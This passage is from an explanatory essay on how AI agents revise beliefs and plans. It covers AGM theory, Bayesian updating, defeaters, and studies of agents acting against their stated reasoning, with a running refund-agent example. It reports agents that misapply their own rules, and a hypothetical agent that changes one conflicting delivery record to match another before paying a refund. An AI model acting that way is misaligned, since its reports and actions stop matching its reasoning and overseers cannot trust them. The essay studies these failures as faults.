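Haiku restated the rule correctly but then decided to call, which conflicted with the rule, on the grounds that its hand had only "marginal strength against multiple opponents". Its action matched its decision, so a check of the final step would have missed the conflict.

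Over 150 hands, Haiku made 1,928 decisions that Wang could fully analyse. He compared them with a reference strategy that applied a similar rule to equity estimated from 500 simulations. Haiku disagreed with the reference 731 times, and 653 of those errors had all four lines in readable form:

| Source of the error | Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Poor estimate of equity | 37.8% | 51.5% |
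| Misapplied its own restated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close decision near a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were risk-averse, meaning that it called, checked or folded when the rule required a raise. Its stated equity averaged 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so most of these were not close decisions. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare the numbers would err in both directions. He thinks cautious remarks about a weak or marginal hand override the rule.

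An experiment supports this explanation. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, but 96.4% of those that remained were risk-averse.

However, the 99.5% figure may overstate Haiku's caution. It depends partly on how often the rule requires a raise, because every departure from a required raise is passive. With no bet to match, the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05, though a sensible player would often check such a hand. The prompt also supplied the rule and required the model to write it down, so some misapplications may show disagreement with a crude rule rather than trouble following it. They are still incoherent, because Haiku presented the rule as the basis for its decision and then decided otherwise without withdrawing it.

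### The belief-action gap

Researchers often call this kind of failure a "knowing-doing gap". *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured it in a game where the model repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. For each option, the model calculates a score that is higher if the option has given high rewards or has rarely been tried. The model counts as knowing what to do if its written scores rank the right option first, and as doing it if it then picks that option. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) measures how much the gap hurts performance in stock-management tasks by comparing the agent with a reference policy that has the same limited information. If the reference policy had more information, the comparison could not distinguish an agent that didn't know what to do from one that knew but didn't act.

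Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated beliefs from a model's internal activity instead of its words. Their agent, based on the open model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. For each move, the researchers estimated how likely the model thought each possible situation was and how much it valued the situations that its moves would lead to. They defined the belief-action gap as

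R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

a is the action the agent took, a′ ranges over all the actions it could have taken, and T(s, a) is the situation that results from taking a in situation s. The function g gives the value of a situation, and E is an average weighted by the estimated beliefs. R is the value lost by not taking the best action according to the agent's own beliefs and values. R is zero if the agent takes that action, even if the beliefs are wrong.

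Suppose the refund agent assigns a probability of 0.8 that the order is eligible, and values a correct outcome at 1 and a wrong one at 0. Refunding has an expected value of 0.8 and refusing has 0.2. If the agent refuses, R = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it refunds, R = 0, although it still has a 20% chance of being wrong. Okcu and colleagues measure the effect of that uncertainty separately, as the amount the agent would gain by knowing the true situation before it acts. Here, that is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

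Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced an action before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The loss due to uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314, and the estimated beliefs became less precise. So the agent's actions fitted its estimated beliefs better after reasoning, but not because it was more certain of where it was.

These results depend on how well the researchers could estimate beliefs and values. They used probes, which are small programs trained to predict a fact, such as the agent's position, from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose an action. After the agent had reasoned, the position probe was exactly right only 13.1% of the time on situations outside its training data, though its prediction was often close.

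The values are even less certain. Okcu and colleagues inferred them from the agent's choices, and the resulting models predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the agent values. They also fitted separate value models before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale. However, the gap fell after reasoning under several settings of the parameter that controls how sharply values determine actions.

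Asking the model directly avoids some of these problems. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, researchers asked it in a separate query whether the way was blocked, and it correctly said yes. But that answer wasn't part of the original trace and may not have influenced the move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also reports a gap between models' actions and the beliefs they state in words, so the evidence for such gaps doesn't come only from probes.

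A difference between a model's stated judgement and its behaviour in separate tests doesn't prove that the agent contradicted itself in either test. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked models which tools a task required, then separately observed which tools they used when doing the task. On tasks that needed no outside tools, GPT-5 scored 94.2 out of 100 for stated judgement and 58.5 for behaviour. GPT-4o scored 24.4 and 46.5, so it acted better than its answers suggested.

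Written reasoning seems to strongly affect what agents do. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the agent's reasoning that said its second-choice move was correct. The agent switched to that move every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if the probability was at least 0.95. Mouseli and Moayedi found that agents followed reasoning written for a different history, even when it conflicted with their own. These results fit Wang's finding that models usually carry out the decision they have just stated.

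### Strained coherence

Sometimes an agent notices a conflict and carries on regardless. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) studies this pattern in coding agents. The paper defines it as a case where the agent explicitly acknowledges a conflict in its reasoning, but its next action doesn't resolve it. An agent can resolve a conflict by gathering information that would settle it, arguing for one side, or changing its plan to accommodate both.

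In one of their examples, the agent had to diagram which variables influence which, given the rule that nothing influences a variable called U. An algorithm produced two arrows pointing to U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the rule, then reversed both arrows. The final diagram was consistent with the rule, but the agent never investigated why the data had led to the original arrows. The refund agent would do something similar if it noticed that the order record and the courier's log gave different delivery dates, changed one to match the other, and issued the refund.

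Pandya and colleagues exclude three kinds of behaviour that look similar:

- **Committing despite doubt.** The agent names its uncertainty and chooses the best available option. For example, it can't reach the courier, so it explains that it will rely on the order record.
- **Trying something different.** The agent acknowledges the limits of one approach and moves to another. Repeated variations on the same approach do count as strained coherence.
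- **Checking a doubtful assumption.** The agent gathers evidence before accepting that the task's description is wrong. This stops being reasonable once the evidence is overwhelming, as when an agent wrote four times that a log file was missing and then ran another check on the same database.

Strained coherence and tool-call conflict overlap, but each can occur without the other. An agent that plans to send $80 and sends $800 without noticing has a tool-call conflict but not strained coherence, because it never acknowledged a conflict. The agent that reversed the arrows did acknowledge one, but its action agreed with the rule it had accepted, so that case is strained coherence without a tool-call conflict.

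The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for the pattern in runs of two coding agents on command-line tasks:

| Agent's model | Flagged runs that failed | Unflagged runs that failed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15 of 16 (94%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 0.003 |
| Gemma4-31B | 9 of 12 (75%) | 17 of 31 (55%) | 0.31 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if flags had nothing to do with failure. The Qwen result is hard to explain by chance, but the Gemma result isn't. The Gemma result may be weaker partly because 13 of the runs contained no written reasoning for the judge to flag. Pandya and colleagues had also developed the judge's instructions from Qwen runs and included three of them as examples, although leaving those three out barely changed the result.

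Counting words such as "but", "wait" and "contradicts" predicted failure about as well as the judge did. Of the Qwen runs, 90% of the half with the most such words failed, compared with 39% of the rest. Among the 16 runs with the highest counts, 14 failed, one fewer than among the 16 the judge flagged. However, the judge quotes the conflict and the action, so a reviewer can check each flag.

The researchers' main caveat is that nobody compared the flags with human labels, so the flags may pick out self-doubt or difficult tasks instead of unresolved conflicts. The judge also read each run to the end, so signs that the agent was failing could have influenced it. In the Qwen runs that were flagged and failed, the first flag typically came 84% of the way through, so the acknowledged conflict may have been a symptom of a run already going wrong.

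### Mismatches in IT incidents and the different rates

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) analysed 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses IT outages on ITBench, a set of simulated incidents. They classified failures using MAST, a list of 14 failure types. One type, a mismatch between reasoning and action, occurred in 92% of failed runs with Kimi-K2 and 94% of runs with GPT-OSS-120B, but only 31% with Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini-3-Flash was also the best at finding the causes of the outages, with an average recall of 75.5%, compared with 28.6% for Kimi-K2 and 12.4% for GPT-OSS-120B.

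This links mismatches to failure but doesn't show that they cause it. The three models differ in many other ways, and weaker models may produce both more mismatches and more failures. Sebin and colleagues first list mismatches among the "fatal" flaws that separate failed runs from successful ones, but then classify them as recoverable and "not always decisive". Their category also includes redundant commands, which need not conflict with anything. Repeated steps appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, often for good reason, since an engineer may check the same measurement several times to see whether a repair is working.

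The studies seem to disagree about how often agents act against their reasoning, but they compare different things:

| Study | What it compares | Counted per | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, final step | Stated decision and the action that follows | Decision | 0.7% to 1.8% disagree |
| Wang, reasoning | Stated numbers and rule, and the decision | Decision | Misapplied in 11.3% (Haiku) and 3.1% (DeepSeek) |
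| Okcu and colleagues | Estimated beliefs and values, and the action | Decision | Average loss of 0.268 after reasoning |
| Pandya and colleagues | An acknowledged conflict and the next action | Run | 36% of Qwen runs and 28% of Gemma runs flagged |
| Sebin and colleagues | Described plan and executed command | Run | 31% to 94%, depending on the model |

The average loss can't be read as a percentage of bad decisions, because a few large losses and many small ones can have the same average. The other figures vary partly because a long run has more chances to go wrong. If an agent had a 1.4% chance of a mismatch at each step and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one in 50 steps would be

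1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51.

If steps were independent, a mismatch rate of about 5% per step would be enough to produce a mismatch in 92% of such runs. Real steps aren't independent, since one mistake often leads to another, but the calculation shows how a low rate per step can produce a high rate per run.

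## What justifies a change of belief or plan

A revision is any change to a commitment, whether a belief or a plan, and it is justified when adequate reasons support it. An agent that announces a new plan before following it avoids acting against its plan, but it may still lack good reason for the change. The opposite of an unjustified reversal is unjustified persistence, in which an agent keeps a commitment after adequate reason to give it up has appeared.

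A standard has to cover both unjustified changes and failures to change, because an agent could avoid every reversal by never changing its mind. *Belief Revision* (Wilie et al., 2024) tested about 30 language models on sequences of premises in which later information could undermine an earlier conclusion. The models generally struggled to revise when they should have, and those that were good at revising often did worse when the new information called for no change. Newer models have replaced these, but the trade-off is a good reason to test for both faults. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) adds that a model should ignore some information altogether.

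### Expansion, contraction and revision

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the dominant formal theory of belief change in 1985, known as AGM after their initials. It represents a person's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything those sentences logically imply. Nobody believes all of that, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that Isaac Levi took K to contain what a person is committed to believing. That reading suits an agent's trace, because we can see the agent's commitments there but not its mind.

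The theory has three operations:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever follows from it and K together. It removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Revision combines the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first gives up the denial of p, then adds p. A rational revision also has to satisfy six basic postulates:

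| Postulate | Formal statement | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p contains all its own consequences | The agent is committed to whatever its new beliefs imply |
| Success | p is in K * p | The agent accepts the new information |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | It adds nothing that the new information and its old beliefs don't imply |
| Vacuity | If ¬p is not in K, then K * p = K + p | It drops nothing if the new information conflicts with nothing |
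| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | It doesn't end up contradicting itself |
| Extensionality | Equivalent sentences give the same result | The wording of the information makes no difference |

Under AGM, an agent should also drop no more beliefs than it has to, a requirement called minimal change. Suppose the refund agent has to stop believing that an order qualifies, which it inferred from "delivery was 17 days ago" and "orders within 30 days qualify". These two premises together imply that the order qualifies, so the smallest change is to give up one of them and keep the other. The agent should choose the better of these two options or, if it ranks them equally, keep only the beliefs common to both, which means giving up both premises.

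### A new delivery date for order 4417

In the original trace, the order record gave 3 March as the delivery date, and the agent planned to refund $80. Suppose that before it pays, it receives a record from the courier that puts delivery on 13 February, 35 days before the request on 20 March. If the agent accepts the new date, its commitments change as follows:

| Commitment | After the revision |
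|---|---|
| Order 4417 arrived on 3 March | Must go |
| 17 days have passed since delivery | Must go |
| The order is eligible | Must go |
| The order record has the right delivery date | Must go |
| Plan: refund the $80 | Must go, unless there is another reason to pay |
| The order record gives 3 March | May stay |
| The shop refunds orders only within 30 days | May stay |
| Today is 20 March | May stay |
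| The price was $80 | May stay |

The order record still gives 3 March, even though the agent now thinks that date is wrong. The agent would misreport its evidence if it claimed the record had always given 13 February, and it would change more than the new date requires if it also began to doubt the price.

"Must go" assumes that the agent keeps the 30-day rule, today's date and the belief that the order came in one delivery. Logic doesn't require it to keep any of these. If the lamp came on 13 February and the shade on 3 March, for example, both records could be right. The agent could also drop the 30-day rule and keep its verdict without contradiction.

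Gärdenfors proposed choosing between such options by ranking beliefs according to their epistemic entrenchment, which is roughly how useful they are for inquiry and deliberation. The agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. People should usually give up a single observation before a law of nature, and a refund agent should usually give up its belief about one delivery date before its belief about the shop's policy. AGM describes how an agent with a given ranking should revise its beliefs, but gives little guidance on whether the ranking is sensible.

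Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) explains why logic can't provide the ranking. Logic determines what follows from a set of beliefs, but not which belief to give up. For example, "the order arrived within 30 days" and "orders that arrived within 30 days qualify" together imply that the order qualifies. If the agent then finds strong evidence that the order doesn't qualify, it may do better to question one of the premises than to accept the conclusion, even though the inference is still valid.

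### What else the theory leaves open

*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on belief change, identifies three further gaps in the theory.

AGM doesn't record where beliefs came from, so it doesn't distinguish inferences from independent observations. Suppose the agent had inferred that Ana delivered the parcel because she drove the route on 3 March. Changing the delivery date to 13 February doesn't contradict this, since she may have driven the route that day too, but the agent no longer has any reason to believe she delivered it. Later theories use belief bases, which list only the beliefs an agent holds independently. If the base contains the delivery date and the driving schedule but not the inference about Ana, replacing the date also removes the inference.

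The theory's Success postulate also requires the agent to accept any new information, so it must accept the courier's date even if the order record is more reliable. The encyclopedia describes several alternatives. In semi-revision, the agent accepts a conflicting claim only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. In selective revision, the agent can accept part of the claim. For example, it can accept that the courier scanned a parcel on 13 February without accepting that the customer received it that day.

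The third gap is repeated revision. Suppose the courier later corrects its own date. The original postulates put few limits on how the agent's earlier revision should affect its next one. *Belief Revision: A Critique* traces the problem to the ranking, because revision produces a new set of beliefs but no new ranking for the next revision to use. This omission is serious because an agent may revise many times in one run.

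Even the idea of giving up as few beliefs as possible is controversial. Under AGM's recovery postulate, removing a belief and then adding it back should restore all the original beliefs. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample about Cleopatra's children, and a refund case can take the same form. The agent reads a letter and believes that both the lamp and the shade arrived broken. It then learns that the letter was about another order, so it gives up even the weaker belief that at least one item was broken. Later, a reliable colleague reports that at least one item was broken but doesn't say which. Under the recovery postulate, the agent should again believe that both were broken, which is unreasonable. Belief bases avoid this result.

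### Jenkins's test of language models

*AGM-Bench* (Jenkins, 2026) turns these postulates into a test for language models. It has 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios, in which new information may contradict what the model was told earlier. The scenarios test Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and Preservation, which protects beliefs that the new information doesn't affect. They also test rules for repeated revision that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997.

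All seven models usually accepted the new information and remained consistent, but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. Under repeated revision, they showed severe "belief inertia", keeping information that the scenario had retracted. They also dropped beliefs that the new information didn't affect, which Jenkins calls collateral damage. In the refund case, an agent would show inertia if it kept counting from 3 March after withdrawing that date, and would cause collateral damage if it dropped the $80 price along with the date.

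Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions but deteriorated faster when they had to revise repeatedly. Both date from early 2025, so the result may not apply to current models, but it shows why a test with only one revision can be misleading. *DeltaLogic* uses such a test. A model draws a conclusion, sees the premises with a minimal edit, and then decides whether to keep or revise the conclusion.

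Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, cite Jenkins's work as evidence that frontier models struggle to revise rationally, and hope that a more structured method could help. In their proposed system for analysing computer programs, a language model grades the evidence for and against each claim separately as absent, weak or strong, so a claim could have both weak evidence for it and strong evidence against it.

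In the basic version, these grades can only rise, which guarantees that the analysis ends. But if the model later finds that it applied a security notice to the wrong version of a program, the grade based on that notice should fall. Mitchell and Wang suggest either limiting the number of downward changes or revising only between rounds. At the end of a round, the system would record the old grades and the reasons for changing them, reset the affected grades, and start again. Mitchell and Wang haven't built or tested the system, so nobody knows yet whether it would reduce the faults Jenkins found.

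### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

AGM treats new information as a sentence to accept, but a reason to give up a belief isn't always a reason to believe its opposite. The philosopher John Pollock used the term "defeater" for information that stops a reason from justifying a belief, and he distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting defeater only removes the support for the original one. For example, the fact that a wall looks red is a reason to believe it is red. Learning that a red light is shining on it undercuts this reason, because a white wall would look red too, but it isn't evidence that the wall is white.

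The difference affects what the refund agent may conclude:

| What the agent learns | Kind of defeater | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The courier's record puts delivery on 13 February | Rebutting | The order is ineligible, if the courier's record is more reliable than the order record |
| The order record it read was for order 4471 | Undercutting | Nothing about eligibility until it finds the right record |
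| The entry for 13 February was a failed delivery attempt | Undercutting, against the courier's record | The order is eligible after all, if the order record still stands |

If an agent judges an applicant "eligible" and then discovers that it read the wrong record, that discovery alone justifies withdrawing the verdict but not changing it to "not eligible". Similarly, in Doyle's truth maintenance system, labelling a claim "out" doesn't label its negation "in".

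The failed delivery attempt is a defeater of a defeater. It restores the original verdict, so an agent could go from "eligible" to "not eligible" and back with good reason each time. A judge therefore can't call an agent inconsistent just because it changes its verdict often.

Harman doesn't expect people to remember their reasons for a belief, but he thinks they should give it up when they come to believe those reasons were no good. An agent must therefore drop a verdict once it knows that it took the verdict from the wrong record.

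### Bayesian updating

Defeaters vary in strength, and AGM has no place for this because it treats a claim as either believed or not. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) points out this limitation and takes Bayesian updating as its standard for rational belief change in language models, while acknowledging that applying it isn't always straightforward. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

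new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose the refund agent is 90% confident that order 4417 arrived within the 30-day period, so its odds are 9 to 1. It then receives reports that the parcel arrived before that period. Each report is three times as likely if the parcel arrived outside the period as if it arrived within it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 3.

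| Independent contrary reports | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |

A copy of the first report adds no evidence, and neither does a note the agent wrote itself. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 0.75. A partly independent report should have an effect between that of a copy and that of a fully independent report.

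The agent also has to decide whether to pay. Suppose a wrongful payment costs the shop $80 and a wrongful refusal costs it $40 in complaints and lost business. If p is the probability that the order qualifies, the expected cost of paying is 80(1 − p) and the expected cost of refusing is 40p. Paying is better when

80(1 − p) < 40p, or p > 2/3.

After one contrary report, the agent should be less confident but still pay. After two, it should refuse or, better, look for more evidence.

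In this example, an agent that writes only unqualified verdicts may seem to ignore the first report and then reverse its verdict because of a later one that is no stronger. Both responses are justified, because the evidence from the reports adds up. A judge who looked only at the evidence just before the reversal would underestimate the agent's reasons for it.

Judges rarely know the right starting probability or likelihood ratio, but they can often tell which way a belief should move and whether one report is a copy of another. They can also fault an agent for giving the same kind of report very different weight at different times without explanation.

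Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *The α-Law of Observable Belief Revision in Large Language Model Inference*, compare models' revisions with a generalised form of Bayes' rule. They tested instruction-tuned models on 4,975 problems from four graduate-level benchmarks and found that the models' revisions fitted the equation

log q₁(i) = α[log q₀(i) + log b(i)] + c

Here q₀(i) and q₁(i) are the model's probabilities for answer i before and after revision, b(i) is the evidence from checking the answer, and c makes the new probabilities add to 1. If the b(i) are likelihoods, setting α = 1 gives Bayes' rule. Farmer and colleagues prove that the probabilities converge under repeated revision if and only if α is below 1.

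A stable process isn't necessarily rational, however. With α = 0.8 and only two possible answers, a model that was 90% confident and found no new evidence would fall to about 85% just by revising. With α = 1, it would stay at 90%, but it could become increasingly confident if it counted the same evidence in every round.

### The threshold rule for tool results

For an agent, much of the new evidence comes from tools. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, ask how much influence a tool result should have on an answer the model already has. They use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0 and a probability of 0.9 has about 2.2. Their formula is

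ρ − η = λ(ν − η)

η is the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer before using a tool, ν is the log-odds that the tool-based view gives it, and ρ is the result of combining the two. The weight λ, which they call revision authority, runs from 0 (ignore the tool) to 1 (adopt the tool-based view completely). For example, if the model gives the correct answer 0.9, the tool-based view gives it 0.6, and λ is 0.5, the combined probability is about 0.79.

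The threshold rule follows from this formula. If η is at least as high as the average ν that the tool would produce, any positive λ increases the expected error, so the best λ is 0. If η is lower, giving the tool a little weight reduces the expected error.

The formula treats the tool-based view as a complete second opinion and averages it with the old belief, whereas Bayes' rule adds the weight of new evidence to the old log-odds. A report that mildly supported a belief held at 0.9 would raise it under Bayes' rule, but the formula can lower it to 0.79. Averaging makes more sense when both opinions rest on much of the same information.

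The rule is also hard to apply in practice because it depends on the model's confidence in the *correct* answer, and which answer is correct isn't known when the model has to decide. When the model is confident in a wrong answer, η is low and the rule favours the tool, but the model can't distinguish this case from one where it is confident and right. The rule is therefore more useful for analysing past runs than for guiding an agent during a run.

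Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on four sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, using models with access to Python and Wikipedia. They used similar cases to estimate a tool's usual effect. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, 15.2% of changes turned a right answer into a wrong one when the model's initial support for the correct answer was above that estimate, compared with 0.5% when it was at or below the estimate.

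High starting confidence explains part of this gap, since a belief near 1 has more room to fall. With the changes shuffled randomly between cases, the correct answer's probability still fell from above one half to below it in 6.1% of the high-support cases, compared with 15.3% in the real data. A stricter shuffle, which matched questions by difficulty, gave 10.2%. The estimate also came from cases of the same kind, so some concentration of harm is expected where tools usually lower the probability.

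A model can change a right answer to a wrong one after a tool returns a correct result. In one multiple-choice question about the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85, the correct option accepted both "98770" and an equivalent formula. The model initially chose that option with 99% confidence. A Python calculation confirmed both the number and the formula, but the model then switched to an option that contained only the number. People examined 240 wrong tool-assisted runs and found that the model had taken in evidence that contradicted its final answer in 34.6% of them, and had misread a correct result, as in this example, in 15.0%.

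In one test, the researchers selected cases in which a model had abandoned a correct answer while using a tool, but was again confident and correct without it. They turned the misleading information into a short clue and gave it to three models without running any tool, varying only how the clue was introduced.

| How the prompt introduced the clue | Average share of answers that flipped |
|---|---|
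| The model's earlier reasoning may have overlooked it | 69.2% |
| An external tool reported it | 49.8% |
| It was additional reference information | 44.1% |
| An external tool reported it, but tools can be wrong | 19.1% |

Some difference would be reasonable, because information from a reliable source deserves more weight. But the suggestion that the model had overlooked something caused the most reversals, even though it named no source. The warning about tools worked like an undercutting defeater, since it gave the model a reason to discount the clue without supporting any particular answer. These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers selected cases where the information had already misled a model. Still, for Qwen3-Coder-30B, the same introductions without a clue flipped at most 9.8% of answers.

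As a practical substitute for the rule, Zhao and colleagues built a controller that compares a run that used tools with one that didn't, and gives more weight to the run whose final probabilities are more concentrated on one answer. Across the three models, this beat an existing confidence-based method by 3.8 percentage points. But the controller can't reliably reject a bad revision, because wrong runs can also be confident. Among wrong tool-assisted runs whose evidence was irrelevant or contradicted their answer, 98.2% still gave that answer a probability of at least 0.8.

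### BayesBench and beliefs turn by turn

A model's final answer doesn't show whether it changed its beliefs by the right amount along the way. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured models' probabilities repeatedly as evidence arrived. It tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

In the simplest task, a model saw 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. Starting with no preference between possible biases, a Bayesian who has seen h heads in t flips gives the next flip a probability of heads of

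(1 + h) / (2 + t).

After 7 heads in 10 flips, this is 8/12, or about 0.67. The models usually moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

The larger models may be less irrational than this suggests. The prompt asked them to predict the next flip by answering A or B, and the researchers used the model's probability of giving each letter as its predicted probability for that outcome. The best single guess for a coin that lands heads 67% of the time is always heads. A model that put most of its probability on the best guess would seem overconfident even if it had estimated the coin's bias correctly. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities don't directly measure what a model believes.

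In another task, the model saw 50 film ratings from one person, worked out which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted their rating of another film. The researchers compared its probabilities with those of a Bayesian on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap):

| Model | Distance for type of viewer | Distance for predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
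| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were closer to the Bayesian in identifying the viewer but further from it in predicting the rating. An agent can therefore improve one belief without correctly updating others that depend on it. The comparison with the Bayesian isn't entirely fair, because it had each type's full distribution of ratings while the models had only the averages.

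BayesBench also found changes of belief that the evidence didn't support. In one task, models judged whether the writer of a Reddit post was at fault in a dispute. They gave a lower probability of fault when they learned the facts by talking with a simulated writer than when they received the same facts without a conversation. The bias was strongest early on, and larger models reduced it as more evidence arrived. All the models tested are from 2024, so current systems may behave differently.

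### When to reconsider a plan

Plans need a different standard from beliefs, because reconsidering them takes time that the agent could use to carry them out. Bratman argues that a plan is useful partly because it resists reconsideration. A person who reconsidered every decision whenever a new option appeared would finish very little. Bratman therefore evaluates people's general habits of reconsidering rather than each occasion separately. A person can rationally stick to a plan without reconsidering it, even if more thought would have led to a slightly better one.

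Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff defined three kinds of commitment to a plan in 1991, in a formal theory of agents with beliefs, goals and intentions:

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

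Suppose the refund agent intends to return $80 to the customer's card, but the bank has closed the card. A blindly committed agent would keep trying. A single-minded agent would stop once it learned that the payment couldn't succeed. An open-minded agent would also stop, because the theory requires an agent to believe that its goals are possible.

The last two strategies lead to different actions after the courier's record of 13 February. The new date doesn't prevent the payment, so a single-minded agent would still refund an order that it now considers ineligible. An open-minded agent would stop if its goal was to pay what the shop owed and it dropped that goal when it found that the shop owed nothing. Open-minded commitment suits a refund agent better, but it lets an agent drop a plan whenever it drops the goal, even for no good reason, so a judge still has to ask why the goal changed.

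None of these strategies specifies how often an agent should check whether its plan still makes sense. David Kinny and Georgeff tested this in 1991 with a simulated grid called Tileworld, where an agent scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared as it moved. "Bold" agents finished their current plan before making another, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. The researchers varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's score as a share of the points available.

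When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better because cautious agents spent time on unnecessary planning. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they abandoned hopeless plans sooner and took advantage of new opportunities. Boldness was an advantage only when planning was slow, since an agent that plans instantly loses no time by reconsidering.

Checking a plan after every step takes time, but it reveals sooner when the plan has become useless. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each check takes as long as a step. If nothing changes, a bold agent, which completes the plan without checking, finishes in 10 units of time, while a cautious agent, which checks after every step, needs 20. If the plan becomes useless during the third step, the cautious agent finds out after 6 units. The bold agent finds out after 10, having taken seven useless steps.

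Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that reconsidered in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. A refund agent could likewise reconsider when a tool result conflicts with the delivery date, rule or price its plan depends on. It should also check all three just before paying, because a payment is hard to reverse, but it has no reason to reconsider the plan after every routine step.

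## Telling a justified revision from an unjustified reversal

A trace can show that an agent changed its verdict from "eligible" to "not eligible" without showing whether it should have. Bayes' rule and the AGM postulates describe how beliefs ought to change, but a judge reading a trace seldom knows the probabilities or rankings they require. The judge can instead use a simpler test and check whether the agent openly withdrew its earlier claim and gave a reason, whether new information arrived before the change, whether the total evidence favours the new claim, or whether the agent's reason caused the change. Each test gets some cases right and others badly wrong.

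### Four tests

An explicit withdrawal of the earlier conclusion is the easiest sign to look for, and it is a criterion in Galileo's rubric. The test works well when the refund agent writes, "That record was for order 4471, so I withdraw 'eligible' until I find the right one." The judge can check the order number in the trace, and the withdrawn verdict can't contradict the next one.

But a stated reason may not justify the reversal. An agent that writes "On reflection I should be more cautious, so the order isn't eligible" gives a reason for withdrawing its verdict, although caution has no bearing on when the parcel arrived. If the judge required a relevant reason, the agent might write that the shop doesn't refund lamps. That would be relevant if it were true, and the judge would have to read the shop's policy to find out that it isn't.

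Zhou and colleagues' definition of contradictory reasoning exempts changes that follow new information, which suggests a different test. If the courier's record of 13 February arrives between "eligible" and "not eligible", the agent has an obvious reason to change its verdict. The judge only has to look for a tool result or message between the two verdicts.

This test gives the wrong result when an agent catches its own mistake. Suppose the agent counts 37 days from 3 March to 20 March, finds the order ineligible, then recounts and gets 17. It has received no new information from outside, but correcting the arithmetic is a good reason to change the verdict. Treating the recount as new information doesn't help, because any further sentence of reasoning would then qualify and the test would exclude nothing. Standard Bayesian theory has the same problem, since it assumes that people already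 know everything that follows from their beliefs. The test can also accept unjustified reversals. If a lookup returns the courier's phone number just before the agent reverses its verdict, the agent has new information, but that information is no reason to reverse.

A judge can handle these cases by comparing the new claim with all the evidence the agent had at that point. The invented rule about lamps fails this test, the recount passes, and the phone number makes no difference. But the judge has to understand the task. Anyone can count days, but judging whether an agent was right to blame a different server for an outage may require diagnosing the outage.

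The evidence test also passes changes that are right by luck. Suppose the agent misreads the delivery date as 3 February and refuses the refund, then reverses its verdict because the customer was polite. The change passes because the order record supports the new verdict, even though politeness has no bearing on whether an order is eligible. Philosophers distinguish between having good reason to believe something and believing it for that reason, and this agent has only the first. The judge also should not test a change against the right answer instead of the evidence, since an agent that reasonably trusts a mistaken log can have good reason to move from a true verdict to a false one.

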